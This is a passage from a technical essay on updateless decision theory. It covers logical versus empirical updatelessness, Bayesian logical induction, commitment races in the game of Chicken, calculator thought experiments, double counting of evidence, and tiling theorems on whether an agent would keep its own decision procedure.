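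The argument also assumes that waiting doesn't itself make an action less valuable. Committing to an action now must be worth no more than the value the agent expects its later self to put on that action if it waits. This assumption can fail if a predictor can recognise a commitment the agent makes now but can't foresee what a more powerful later self will decide. In Newcomb's problem, such a predictor might put in the million only if the agent has already committed to one box. An agent that waited would then find the opaque box empty, however carefully it reasoned afterwards.

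Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi can break the assumption too. If the agent would pay $10 for an even digit and receive $100 for an odd one, committing now to pay is worth $45. If it waits, and its later self would refuse to pay after learning that the digit is even, Omega gives it nothing when the digit is odd. The later self then values paying at −$10 for an even digit and $0 for an odd one, or −$5 on average. More thought is valuable when its results help the agent choose among actions whose payoffs are already fixed, but this is little guide to the problems for which people proposed logical updatelessness. UDT1.01's correction for early commitments is meant to handle the exceptions.

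### Bayesian logical induction

UDT1.01 is meant to let an agent act well without planning for every belief state. Another approach is to assign probabilities to belief states so that the agent can include them in its policy. In unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe, Sam Eisenstat showed how to reinterpret a logical inductor's changes of belief as Bayesian updates. He called the result Bayesian logical induction.

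His method divides sentences into small and large ones. On any day, the small sentences are those to which the market assigns real prices. In the standard algorithm, these are the sentences that some trader buys or sells. All the rest are large, including any sentence that states the full price list for that day or a later one. The definition of a logical inductor constrains the probabilities of small sentences but puts almost no constraint on those of large ones, so Eisenstat could assign the large sentences whatever probabilities he needed.

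He began with a logical inductor that already obeys the basic rules of probability on each day. It gives probability 1 to every tautology of simple logic, such as "φ or not φ", and adds the probabilities of two sentences that such logic shows to be incompatible. He then built a new inductor with four properties:

1. It gives small sentences the same probabilities as the original, apart from some rounding that leaves a finite number of possible price lists.
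2. If it supposes that a particular price list will appear on a later day, it adopts the prices on that list.
3. If it supposes two lists for two different days, it adopts the prices for the later day.
4. Its present probability for any sentence is the average of tomorrow's possible prices, weighted by how likely it thinks each list is.

The last property is the equation

P_today(φ) = Σ P_today(tomorrow's list is Q) × Q[φ]

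where the sum runs over the possible lists Q, and Q[φ] is the price of φ on that list.

Suppose "the digit is even" costs 50 cents today. The inductor might give a probability of ¼ to the lists in which tomorrow's price is 80 cents, ½ to those in which it is still 50 cents, and ¼ to those in which it is 20 cents. The average is 50 cents, as the equation requires. If the price in tomorrow's list is 80 cents, the inductor conditions on the large sentence describing that list and moves to 80 cents. The change counts as a Bayesian update on one observation, the new list, whether the price rose because of a new theorem or because a successful trader became richer.

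Garrabrant's *Universal Inductors* also looked for a prior behind logical induction, but its agent conditioned on theorems, which left it certain about distant digits of pi once it had noticed the pattern in earlier ones. In Eisenstat's approach, the observations are the inductor's own later beliefs, so the agent is uncertain about what it will come to think, including how it will respond to a calculation it hasn't finished.

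The four properties don't determine how likely each list should be. In the example, the inductor could give equal probability to prices of 60 and 40 cents, and the average would still be 50. It could even be certain that tomorrow's list will be identical to today's. Demski and colleagues call that solution unsatisfying, because any change in the prices would then be an update on something with probability zero. That certainty would also clash with the inductor's small beliefs, since logical inductors do change their prices and eventually learn that they do. The construction therefore gives UDT a set of observations, but it needs more conditions before the agent can sensibly weigh one observation against another.

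Demski and his co-authors sketch a variant that avoids the rounding. It replaces the sum with an integral and uses the probability that tomorrow's prices will be very close to a given list. This makes the construction smoother but doesn't settle which lists the agent ought to expect.

### From belief states to decisions

Martín Soto and Demski had already tried to build a decision theory in this area with *Logically updateless decision-making*, which they presented at a symposium in 2023. Logical induction alone doesn't support a suitable version of UDT, so they added conditions on the agent's beliefs that let them specify a version for an agent that is uncertain about computations. This went further than asking an agent to act on its early mathematical beliefs without saying how those beliefs assign a value to each action.

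Two years later, Demski and colleagues wrote that this version of UDT "is not a very good one" and that it did not lead to a theorem showing that such an agent would keep its own decision procedure. They gave no fuller diagnosis, but their list of remaining problems shows that a better version would need the agent to judge what would follow from acting in a certain way in each future belief state, as well as give that state a probability.

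UDT 1.0 makes this judgement by conditioning on a statement of the form "in belief state Q, my policy takes action a". The statement is long because Q is a full list of prices, with thousands of entries. The agent's useful knowledge about consequences is mostly in short sentences, such as "Omega doesn't reward agents who would refuse". The definition of a logical inductor doesn't guarantee that the agent will apply that knowledge to a particular belief state of this size. The agent might be confident of the general rule and still expect a reward for refusing in that state.

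In 2025, Demski and his co-authors conjectured that two further conditions would help. Soto proposed the first, universal instantiation, which requires an agent to be at least as confident in each instance of a general statement as in the statement itself. If the agent is 95% confident that Omega never rewards anyone who would refuse, it must be at least 95% confident that Omega does not reward anyone who would refuse in belief state Q, however long the description of Q is. The agent can then apply what it knows about small sentences to large ones.

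The second condition is that expected values add up. If the agent expects to lose an average of $5 by paying when asked and to gain an average of $50 from Omega's reward, it must expect the two together to bring $45. An ordinary Bayesian's expected values always add up this way, but those from a logical inductor's large beliefs don't have to. Without this condition, an agent could have a sensible estimate of each consequence of an action but an absurd estimate of the action as a whole.

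Demski and his co-authors conjecture that some version of these conditions, together with Bayesian logical induction, is enough to adapt UDT 1.0 to agents that learn by thinking. They have not proved this or settled on the exact form of the conditions. They also want the agent to treat the results of its reasoning the way UDT 1.1 treats demonstration tosses of a biased coin, but nobody has shown which conditions on the agent's early beliefs would make it do so.

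## Updating on calculations but not on observations

Nobody has a finished theory of logical updatelessness, so an obvious option is to leave it out, as a commenter proposed in a 2024 exchange with Martín Soto. In this proposal, the agent has a prior over possible universes and receives observations through a channel. It uses the prior to choose how it will respond to those observations, but it updates on anything it calculates internally.

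An agent that updates on calculations but not on observations pays Omega when a coin lands heads, but not when it has worked out that a fixed digit of pi is even.

The commenter thought this was the natural place to draw the line, because an agent that updates on calculations but not on observations never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly and can still cooperate in real-life Newcomb-like problems. It would do badly in a world full of logical counterfactual muggings, but the commenter saw no reason to expect many of them. If one did come up, the agent might be able to commit to paying beforehand, for instance by building another agent that would pay. The commenter was somewhat drawn to treating empirical and logical uncertainty alike, but was more put off by the problems that logical updatelessness creates.

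In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that follows the proposal updates on its simulation and gets $1,000 instead of $1 million.

The claim about real life is the easiest to accept. People mostly try to predict what others would do after seeing something. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker wants to know whether her passenger will pay once he can see the city, and a lender wants to know whether a borrower will repay once he has the money. Empirical updatelessness covers both cases. The predictions don't have to be very accurate. In counterfactual mugging with $10 at stake against $100, paying is the better policy as long as Omega is right more than 55% of the time.

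### Commitment races

The claim that the agent never has a reason to avoid thinking is a response to a problem called a commitment race. The usual illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or keep going. Suppose each driver's payoffs are as follows:

| | The other swerves | The other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | $0 | −$10 |
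| Go straight | $10 | −$100 |

A driver who watches his opponent and does the opposite will never crash. But if she knows his strategy, she will go straight and collect $10. He could have prevented this by visibly committing to go straight before she decided. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit first.

Soto argues that the race extends to thinking. A driver can learn what his opponent will do by watching her car, but also by thinking about her character or the game's incentives. If he works out that she will go straight, he will swerve, so he may want to commit before he thinks any further.

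Let c be his probability that she has already committed to going straight. If she hasn't, she will notice his commitment and swerve. Committing is then worth

$10 × (1 − c) − $100 × c = $10 − $110 × c

If he waits instead and she has committed, he swerves and loses $10. Suppose that if she hasn't committed, they both swerve. Waiting is then worth −$10 × c, so committing is better if c is below 10%. If both drivers start with c at 5%, each values committing at $4.50 and waiting at −$0.50, so they both commit and lose $100 each.

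Each driver has done what looked best from their own prior. Demski describes a meeting between two fully updateless agents as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Each agent wants to move first, but also wants to know how the other will react.

Soto sees this as a basic trade-off between learning and strategic advantage. An agent that lets its action depend on a piece of information can respond well to it, but others can exploit that dependence. The agent can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depended on what the agent had learned, others could exploit it too, and if it didn't, the agent would be updateless.

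The trade-off would disappear if the agent could foresee every use of a fact. In Soto's example, an agent expects a quiz host to ask for the parity of the trillionth digit of pi. It could plan to calculate the digit on the show, give the answer, and then forget it. Usually, though, an agent doesn't know which situations it will face or which facts will help.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed functional decision theory with Nate Soares, objected that an updateless agent doesn't need to stay ignorant of anything. In his view, learning means responding to new information as one's past self would have wanted. An agent that does this cannot lose by learning a fact unless somebody punishes it just for knowing that fact, and the punisher would have to give something up.

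Soto agreed, and said that his picture of an agent frightened of information was a caricature. An updateless driver can find out whatever he likes about his opponent, but he decides in advance whether to let it affect his driving. He makes this decision using his prior, and a driver with a different prior may make an incompatible one. Soto doubted that greater intelligence would solve this problem. As a Go-playing program improves, it beats humans more easily, but it does not beat copies of itself more easily.

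Yudkowsky's point also counts against the commenter's proposal, because information mainly harms agents that update on it. An agent that updates on calculations sometimes has a reason to avoid thinking. For example, it would do better against Drescher's predictor if it could not run the simulation.

We can still make the weaker claim that such an agent doesn't fix its policy using poor early beliefs about mathematics. It can think about the other driver for as long as it likes and then act on its conclusion. If it concludes that she will go straight, it swerves and loses $10 instead of $100.

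Even this assumes that the agent cannot bind itself. The calculation with c didn't require either driver to be updateless. Any driver who can commit, and who otherwise expects to give way, has the same motive to hurry. The commenter wanted the agent to use commitments in logical muggings, but an agent that can do that can also commit in Chicken.

Another participant suggested going straight anyway, with some probability s, against an opponent who has already committed. The opponent then gets $10 − $110 × s on average. If s is above 1/11, or about 9%, she would have done better if both drivers had swerved, so she has no reason to commit if she can foresee this response.

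An agent with only empirical updatelessness can follow this policy if it sees her commit, because it chose its response before the observation. If it instead deduces her commitment from her program, it treats the commitment as settled, like the contents of Drescher's box, and swerves. An opponent who understood this would do best to commit in a way the agent could deduce but not observe.

Soto had doubts about the policy itself. Once a driver knows that his opponent will go straight, he seems to have little reason to go straight too, except a sense of fairness. The opponent might also have a different idea of what is fair, and punish drivers who don't share it.

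### Other agents and later commitments

Soto's main worry about the proposal was that other agents might not give up the advantages of committing early. If he were sure that everyone else would give them up, he would too. But several patterns of behaviour can each be stable once everyone expects them, and agents with different priors might commit to incompatible ones before they had learned enough to agree. He didn't think assuming that all agents would use the correct decision theory solved this, because they might disagree about which one is correct.

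The commenter asked why it would matter if some agents were updateless about logic. One possible answer comes from the game of Chicken. Suppose a fraction c of drivers always commit to going straight, and the rest watch and respond. Committed drivers average $10 − $110 × c per game and responsive drivers average −$10 × c. Committed drivers do better until c reaches 10%, where both strategies lose $1 per game on average. So if people copied whatever paid best, a population of responsive drivers would not stay entirely responsive.

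But responsive drivers never lose more than $10 in a game, while committed drivers can lose $100. Soto compared this to gambling, where people who limit the share of their wealth they bet tend to outlast those who maximise expected wealth. Agents that update might survive longer for the same reason, but they might also lose most of their resources to agents that exploit them. Soto did not claim to know which effect would be larger.

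He also objected to relying on later commitments, because the agent has to choose one before it has thought much about the situation and may choose badly. The commenter replied that commitments were only a patch for some cases, like the patch an evidential agent would use in a world full of transparent boxes. The commenter was willing to lose some value in the cases where it failed.

The patch is less useful than it sounds because the agent has to act before it learns that the digit is even. After that, like Slepnev's AI, it won't build something that pays. It therefore has to recognise that a mugging is coming while it is still ignorant, and judge the stakes using the beliefs it has then, which are the same early mathematical beliefs that make logical updatelessness so difficult. The proposal makes the agent rely on these beliefs less often but doesn't improve them.

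How much this matters depends on how common logical muggings are. Soto accepted that Omega's game would be rare, but said bargaining between agents could have the same structure. Soto's discussion seemed to show logical updatelessness leading to terrible decisions, so the commenter asked for a bargaining case in which it helps, but the exchange ended without one.

Dai's paperclip and staples maximizers are a possible answer to the claim that agents rarely gain by ignoring their calculations, because both can expect far more of what they value if they ignore the digit of pi. His version with two people negotiating over the goals of an AI is more realistic. But each side gains only if it can rely on the other to ignore its own calculations, and neither example shows how often that would be possible. The claim is therefore plausible but largely untested.

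### What counts as an observation

Soto also objected that no sharp line separates logical from empirical information. He was drawing on the philosopher W. V. Quine, whose essay "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) attacked the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, and synthetic truths, which depend on what the world is like. Quine described a person's beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges. When experience conflicts with the web, the person can choose which beliefs to revise, and even the laws of logic can be revised.

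Soto was unsure whether this philosophical problem had practical consequences. For the sake of argument, he assumed that all the agents that matter would classify information the same way.

The commenter saw no need for this assumption. Once a designer has specified an agent's prior and observation channel, anything that arrives through the channel is an observation, and anything the agent works out internally is a calculation. Agents that classify borderline cases differently can discuss them.

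Someone else in the discussion defended the distinction differently, arguing that unlimited computing power could settle a mathematical question but not an empirical one.

In these replies, the commenter sorts information by how the agent gets it, while the other participant sorts it by subject. The two methods give the same result for a coin that the agent sees and for a digit that it calculates in its head. They give different results for a digit that the agent reads off a calculator, because the digit is a mathematical fact but reaches the agent as an observation.

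Quine's argument is a bigger problem for the division by subject than for the division by channel, because an agent can tell whether a signal came from outside without a theory of analytic truth. But the commenter's dividing line then has to give sensible results for calculators.

### Nesov's unreliable calculator

In a thought experiment by Nesov, a student taking a test has to say whether Q is even, where Q is a number given by a complicated formula. She can't work it out herself and thinks odd and even are equally likely. Her calculator is right 99% of the time and makes its errors at random. It shows "even", so she writes that down. Omega then asks her what to write on her answer sheet in the branch where the calculator showed "odd" for the same formula.

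The student is now 99% sure that Q is even, and the parity of Q is the same in every branch. This suggests that Omega should write "even" on the other sheet too. Her prior suggests otherwise:

| | Calculator shows "even" | Calculator shows "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| Q is even | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| Q is odd | 0.5% | 49.5% |

Suppose a correct answer earns 100 points. If the answer in each branch matches that branch's calculator, the average score is 99. If the answer is "even" in both branches, the average is 50. An updateless student therefore tells Omega to write "odd" on the other sheet, although her calculator shows "even".

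One commenter calculated that copying the answer across branches also averages 99. This is correct if Omega picks a branch at random and writes that branch's reading on every sheet, since there is then a 99% chance that every sheet is right and a 1% chance that every sheet is wrong. But in Nesov's problem, Omega makes its offer only in a branch where the calculator shows "even". As in the muggings, the best policy depends on how Omega chooses when to appear.

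The commenter's proposal handles this case well. The calculator's reading is an observation, so the agent doesn't update on it and has Omega write "odd". If the agent instead proves that Q is even, it updates on the proof and has Omega write "even" on both sheets, which is also sensible because a valid proof holds in every branch.

This approach goes wrong when the agent's own arithmetic is also right only 99% of the time. Suppose the agent calculates that Q is even, and Omega asks what to write in the branch where the same calculation gave "odd". The probabilities are the same as in the table. But because the result came from an internal calculation, the agent updates on it and has Omega write "even", a policy worth 50 points instead of 99. Updating here should depend on whether the process can make random errors, and an internal process can make them as easily as an external one.

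### Counting the same evidence twice

A different calculator puzzle gives an argument for empirical updatelessness that doesn't involve Omega. An agent assigns a probability of ½ to a mathematical statement, such as that some square number leaves a remainder of 139,926 when divided by 314,159. A calculator that is right 99% of the time indicates that the statement is true. Someone then offers the agent a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false.

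An ordinary bettor updates to odds of 99 to 1 and refuses the bet because its expected value is 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01.

Now suppose that the universe is so large that it contains N copies of the agent, each with its own calculator and the same offer. The agent cares about the total winnings of all the copies. It also reasons evidentially, so it assumes that every copy that saw the same reading will make the same choice. If the statement is true, 0.99N copies saw "true" and will win $1 each. If it is false, only 0.01N copies saw "true", and they will lose $1,000 each, or $10N in total. Using its updated probabilities, the agent values the bet at

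0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N ≈ $0.88N

and accepts. It has counted the calculator's reading twice, first in the probability that the statement is true and then in the number of copies that are betting. Multiplying 99 to 1 by 99 to 1 gives odds of 9,801 to 1, so the agent bets as though it were about 99.99% sure.

The agent avoids this mistake if it keeps its prior probability of ½. The bet is then worth ½ × $0.99N − ½ × $10N, or about −$4.5N, and the agent refuses. The calculation still counts 99 times as many copies if the statement is true as if it is false, so the agent bets at the right odds without updating.

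Updating can go much further wrong if the agent controls how many copies there are. Suppose a $10 lottery ticket has a 1% chance of winning $100, and the agent wants to give as much money as possible to charity. It plans to buy a ticket and, if it wins, to make 1,000 copies of itself in the state it is in now. Under the self-indication assumption, its credence that it is in a winning world is

(0.01 × 1,001) / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 91%

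It therefore values the ticket at $91, when the ticket is really worth $1.

These cases favour updatelessness about observations, which the commenter wanted to keep. But double counting can also affect an agent that updates only on calculations. Suppose Y₁ and Y₂ are independent mathematical statements, each with a prior probability of ½. Half of the N copies try to prove Y₁ and the other half Y₂. For simplicity, a copy always succeeds if its statement is true, and no copy has time to try both.

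A copy that has proved Y₁ gives a probability of ½ to both statements being true. Someone offers every copy that has found a proof a bet that wins $1 if both are true and loses $1.50 if only one is. If both are true, all N copies have found a proof and will take the same bet. If only one is true, just N/2 have. The copy that proved Y₁ therefore values the bet at

½ × N × $1 − ½ × (N/2) × $1.50 = $0.125N

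and accepts. Before anyone tried to prove anything, there was a ¼ chance that both statements were true and a ½ chance that exactly one was. The policy of accepting is therefore worth

¼ × N × $1 − ½ × (N/2) × $1.50 = −$0.125N

A bookmaker can exploit this with two bets. The agent makes the first before it tries to prove its statement, and the bookmaker offers the second only if the agent succeeds.

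| Outcome | First bet | Second bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both statements are true | −$1.00 | +$0.70 | −$0.30 |
| Only the agent's own statement is true | +$1.10 | −$1.20 | −$0.10 |
| The agent's own statement is false | $0 | No bet | $0 |

The first bet is worth 2.5 cents on average, so the agent accepts it. It then accepts the second because it gives twice as much weight as it should to the outcome in which both statements are true. Together, the bets can lose money but never make any. Vincent Conitzer had already published a nearly identical pair of bets that uses coin tosses instead of proofs.

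This problem arises only if a copy that proved Y₁ treats its choice as evidence about copies that proved Y₂. If it considers only the copies that proved Y₁, there are N/2 of them whether or not Y₂ is true, so nothing is double counted. Such cases are also less common than unreliable instruments, and the lottery trick has no obvious equivalent for proofs. The argument against updating is therefore stronger for observations than for calculations, which gives some support to the line the commenter draws between them.

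*Operationalizing FDT* draws a similar line to avoid double counting, and says this requires a boundary between working through an argument internally and using an external calculator. It calls this boundary "arbitrary and ugly" and leaves open whether there is a better way.

The boundary rarely matters in ordinary life. An agent whose policy is to bet at up to 99 to 1 on whatever its calculator shows will behave just like one that updates on the reading.

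Whether an agent calculates a fact or observes it matters in counterfactual mugging with a fixed digit of pi. An agent that calculates that the digit is even updates on the result and refuses to pay. If it can only read "even" off a calculator, it still uses a prior that gives each parity a probability of ½, so it pays, provided that Omega predicts what it would do after that reading. If an engineer built the same calculator into the agent's processor, the agent would refuse again. An agent that expected to face Omega would therefore rather look the digit up than calculate it.

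## Whether an agent with only the empirical part would keep it

An agent that would rather look up a digit than calculate it has some reason to change how it treats its own calculations. The main argument for being updateless is reflective consistency, so if an agent that is updateless only about observations wants to rewrite itself, the argument for adopting the empirical part also counts against adopting that part alone.

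For a long time, nobody had proved that even full UDT would choose not to modify itself. A property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it, so that it repeats from one moment to the next like tiles on a floor. Most early work on tiling concerned agents that act only on proofs. Such an agent can trust a successor that uses the same proof system only if it knows that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about itself can prove every statement, including false ones.

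Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* later outlined conditions under which an expected utility maximizer would tile. A logical inductor meets some of these conditions in the limit. In 2025, Demski and colleagues published what they believe are the first tiling theorems for UDT, which they call mathematical sketches.

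### A theorem for UDT 1.1

In this setup, some of an agent's actions are self-modifying, meaning they force its policy to give particular responses to particular other observations. Each of these actions has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the policy unchanged. For example, a robot can rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, or go through the same motions without changing anything.

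Any policy π that includes self-modification has an effective policy, eff(π), which describes the same outward behaviour without it. To find eff(π), one replaces each self-modification with the pretence and writes the forced responses directly into the policy. The theorem then needs one assumption, policy fairness, which is that only effective behaviour matters:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(U | π* = π₁) = E(U | π* = π₂)

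Under this assumption, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. Let π be any self-modifying policy. Since eff(π) contains no self-modification, eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). So π and eff(π) have the same effective behaviour and, by fairness, the same expected utility. An agent can therefore do as well by choosing eff(π) as by rewriting itself under π.

Suppose that before Omega tosses its coin, an engineer offers to wire the agent so that it will pay. Accepting is worth $45. For a UDT 1.1 agent, declining and then paying anyway is also worth $45, so it gains nothing by accepting, though it might still accept because the theorem allows indifference. An updateful agent would accept the wiring, just as it would sign a contract to pay.

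Some fairness assumption is unavoidable, because an environment could otherwise punish agents just for keeping their decision theory. Demski and his co-authors think it is fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it can walk another way, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. What counts as fair also depends on the theory. According to Arbital, the payoff in a fair problem for an updateless theory may depend on what the agent would do given any observation. For an updateful theory, it may depend only on what the agent does given the observations it actually gets. Counterfactual mugging is therefore fair for an updateless theory but not for an updateful one.

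Policy fairness is a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose that other agents reason much as this one does today, but not as it will after a year of calculation. Committing now is then evidence that they will commit too, while making the same choice in a year is very little evidence of that. The agent behaves the same way in both cases but its expected utility differs, so policy fairness fails. A year of calculation is more likely to cause this than seeing how a coin landed, because calculation changes how the agent reasons.

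The theorem also uses a single expected value, E, throughout. That suits a logically omniscient agent, because calculations can't change its E. Such an agent can only be updateless about observations, so the empirical part of UDT is the whole of UDT for it, and the theorem applies. But an agent that updates on its calculations gets a new E each time it finishes one, and the theorem doesn't show whether that agent will be content with what it does under the next E.

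A stable agent can still do badly. The agent that refuses Omega for fifty years because of an imaginary lizard reward can satisfy every condition of the theorem, in which case it will never want to be different.

### Trusting a choice one can't predict

Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this theorem either, because a UDT 1.1 agent settles everything in one maximization and so never has to trust a decision it hasn't already made. They want a result that respects Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's "Vingean principle", under which an agent may be unable to predict what its later self will do and has to trust that self on more general grounds. UDT 1.0 fits the principle better because it chooses one response at a time and stays uncertain about the others.

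But an agent using UDT 1.0 sometimes prefers to change itself. In the button problem, suppose the agent's prior probability of pressing green on its second turn is 1/5, and that on its first turn it can also rewire its second response. Pressing red is then worth $4, pressing green $2, and pressing green while rewiring itself to press green again $10. Any theorem about UDT 1.0 has to exclude coordination failures like this one.

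The simplest way to prove a tiling theorem is to assume that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. Demski and his co-authors object that the agent then trusts itself only because it has assumed that its decisions are good, not because of how it makes them.

Their main theorem replaces this with five narrower assumptions:

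1. Each self-modification fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and that response is not itself a self-modification.
2. A self-modification is worth the same as the pretence plus the forced response.
3. The agent is certain that it will choose its other response by UDT 1.0, though it need not know what the response will be.
4. It is certain that the best other response, considered alone, also belongs to the best pair of responses.
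5. It expects at least as much from "my other response will be whichever one belongs to the best pair" as it expects from the best pair itself.

By the second assumption, a self-modification is worth the same as some pair of responses, the first of which is only a pretence, so it is worth no more than the best such pair. By the fifth, the agent can do at least as well by picking the right action now and leaving the other response to "whichever one belongs to the best pair". The third and fourth assumptions imply that UDT 1.0 will choose that response anyway, so supposing it adds nothing. The agent's best ordinary action is therefore already at least as good as the self-modification.

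The argument depends mostly on the fifth assumption, "Faith in Joint Argmax". Suppose the agent's later self will choose between two actions, which the agent, considering them one at a time, values at $10 and $4. UDT 1.0 will pick the first. But if the agent has not yet compared them, it might give each an even chance of being chosen. It then expects only $7 from leaving the choice open, so rewiring itself to take the first action looks $3 better.

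A logically omniscient agent can't make this mistake, because it knows how every comparison will turn out. Any other agent will overestimate how good its later choice will be, unless it somehow knows the value of that choice without knowing what the choice is. Demski and his co-authors compare such knowledge to knowing the value of your next chess move before finding the move, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The theorem doesn't require the agent to know its future actions, but it does require the agent to know their value, and working out that value is a large part of what an agent that learns by calculating still has to do.

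The theorem is also restricted to self-modifications that change a single response, whereas becoming a different kind of agent changes many. Demski and his co-authors expect that they can relax this restriction a good deal, but not completely. An agent that changes itself permanently never sees all the consequences, so it can't learn from experience whether the change was good.

### Learning how good one's choices are

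*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an undated manuscript apparently by Eduard Kapelko, a PhD student in mathematics, tries to replace this knowledge with experience. It first lets the agent undervalue its later choice by some amount ε. The rest of the proof does not increase this error, so no self-modification can look more than ε better than the best ordinary action. In the example with the $10 and $4 actions, ε is $3.

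The manuscript then puts the agent in a problem that repeats forever. It uses the theory in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), which describes rational choice without logical omniscience. In this theory, an agent considers hypotheses, each with a recommended option and a promised reward. If the promised reward is higher than the agent expects to earn, the agent can keep ignoring the hypothesis only if it has tested it and found its record poor. In the long run, the agent also can't expect more reward on average than it gets. Under suitable conditions, the average of ε over many rounds tends to zero, although ε can still be large in any one round.

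This is real progress on the fifth assumption, but the first version of the full theorem needs others that are hard to accept. One is that the agent's response to one observation is no evidence about its response to another. Without this assumption, an action can be better in every case and still look worse. Suppose one action earns 0.9 if the agent's other response is good and 0.2 if it is bad, while a second action earns 0.1 less in each case. If taking the first action is a sign that the other response will be bad, and taking the second is a sign that it will be good, the agent values the first at 0.2 and the second at 0.8.

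The theorem also assumes that the agent's best action is not a self-modification. This is very nearly what a tiling theorem is supposed to prove, so all that remains is to show that the agent's estimates are accurate. A second version of the theorem no longer assumes that responses are independent, and it allows the agent to choose a policy that isn't the best, but it still assumes that the best action is not a self-modification.

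A third version avoids both. The agent commits to trying every combination of responses infinitely often, but in a shrinking share of the rounds. Each self-modification is worth the same as some combination of ordinary responses, and the agent eventually learns which combination is best, so self-modification gains the agent nothing in the long run. This argument is much more convincing, but it requires that the problem repeat and that average payoffs stay the same.

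Logical counterfactual mugging shows how much that leaves out. If Omega used a new digit each time and the agent couldn't calculate any of them, paying would earn an average of $45 a round at stakes of $10 and $100, so the agent would learn to pay. If Omega used the same even digit every time, the agent would lose $10 each round it paid and would learn to refuse.

The manuscript also has the agent compare "keep my procedure" with "change it" using the beliefs it has in a single round. This leaves open the case where the successor has separate beliefs, so the manuscript doesn't establish that an agent would trust a later self that had calculated more. An agent that is updateless only about observations would have such a later self.

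### An offer before the calculation

Suppose an agent with only the empirical part can't calculate a certain digit of pi at nine in the morning but will be able to by noon, when it will face logical counterfactual mugging with $10 to lose or $100 to gain. At nine, someone offers to replace the agent's decision procedure with one that is also updateless about calculations.

Under its present procedure, the agent would refuse at noon and earn nothing, while the replacement is worth $45. The agent therefore accepts the replacement, just as Slepnev's AI would write a program that pays. The table shows the replacement's value according to the agent's beliefs at the time of the offer, alongside the value of the same offer in the coin version.

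| When the offer comes | Mugging with a coin | Mugging with a digit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent knows the result | $0 | $45 |
| After it learns that the result is heads, or even | $0 | −$10 |

The agent never has a reason to change in the coin case, because it already pays. In the digit case, it wants to change at nine but would regret the change at noon. An ordinary updateful agent has the same conflict over the coin.

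I don't think extending Arbital's idea of fairness would defend the agent. The extension would count a problem as unfair if it depends on what an agent would do after a calculation gave an impossible result. The agent's wish to change would then be due to the unfair problem. But Demski's test for reflective inconsistency covers whatever happens in normal operation, including calculating a digit.

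A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* argued from offers of this kind that reflective consistency requires full updatelessness. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few axioms ranks those gambles by expected utility. At nine o'clock, the offer is a gamble that wins $100 on odd and loses $10 on even, and the axioms apply to gambles on mathematics too. The commenter concluded that studying theories without full updatelessness is a waste of time because an AI wouldn't keep them for long.

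The argument shows that the half-updateless agent is unstable, provided that it has a sensible probability for the digit and hears of the offer in time. But "full" is too strong. At nine, the agent gains by committing to ignore a result it doesn't have yet. If it had calculated the digit at eight and found it even, the same commitment would cost it $10. The argument therefore supports being updateless about whatever the agent has yet to learn, by looking or by calculating, when it gets the chance to commit. It gives no reason to ignore what the agent already knows, whereas the original UDT acts on beliefs from before the agent learned any of it.

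In his reply, Demski didn't dispute the arithmetic. He said that getting the original kind of updatelessness to work well with logical induction was difficult at best and might be impossible. If reflective consistency and logical uncertainty turn out to be incompatible, he wrote, "that puts us in an awkward position". He saw two ways out. An agent might achieve reflective consistency without being updateless in mixed-upside cases like the mugging, or researchers might have to abandon reflective consistency and find another way to get what they had wanted from it.

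The two positions are compatible. The commenter's argument shows that an agent with only the empirical part would accept a replacement, but it doesn't show that the agent would ever settle on a design. An agent that learns by calculating might want to change its design at every stage of its life.

### Committing from what one knows now

Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of idealized universal agents, argued in 2025 that an updateless agent may not recover from a poor prior, and that extending updatelessness to mathematics makes this problem much worse. An ordinary Bayesian usually recovers, because reasonable priors tend to come into agreement as evidence accumulates. An agent that is also updateless about mathematics may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about a piece of mathematics.

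Wyeth prefers an evidential agent that treats the choice of a policy as one more decision. It makes the commitments that look best given everything it currently knows, including all the mathematics it has done. Such an agent can commit to paying over a coin that Omega will toss tomorrow, or over a digit it has yet to calculate. It refuses to pay over a coin it has already seen land heads, or over a digit it already knows is even. It therefore keeps both the empirical and the logical parts of UDT, but only for facts it has not yet learned when it commits.

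In a follow-up, *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, Wyeth maintains that his objection would hold even if agents had no mathematical uncertainty. In his example, Omega tosses a coin and offers the agent $10 on tails. On heads, it pays the agent $1,000 if the agent would have refused the $10. Before the toss, refusing has an expected value of $500 and accepting has an expected value of $5, so an agent that knew the rules would modify itself to refuse. But if the agent learns that the coin landed tails before it hears the rules, Wyeth thinks its best option is probably to take the $10. He thinks powerful agents would want to stop updating from now on, but sees no strong reason for them to undo the updates they have already made.

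A common argument for UDT is that if an agent would turn itself into a UDT agent at the first opportunity, its designers might as well have built one. Wyeth answers that the designers know things that a new agent's prior leaves out. A UDT agent with a broad prior makes sacrifices, which he calls a tax, for worlds that its designers already know to be unreal. He would have the agent keep updating at least until it knows more than its designers do. They could prevent it from rewriting itself until then, or give it a prior that makes it wary of doing so. For people, he recommends a conservative UDT that starts from fairly recent beliefs, "perhaps everything you know at this moment".

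The complaint about the tax applies much more to a prior that omits what the designers know than to the decision rule. A UDT agent that started from its designers' present beliefs would still pay in muggings over later coin tosses, and Wyeth's conservative version has much the same effect.

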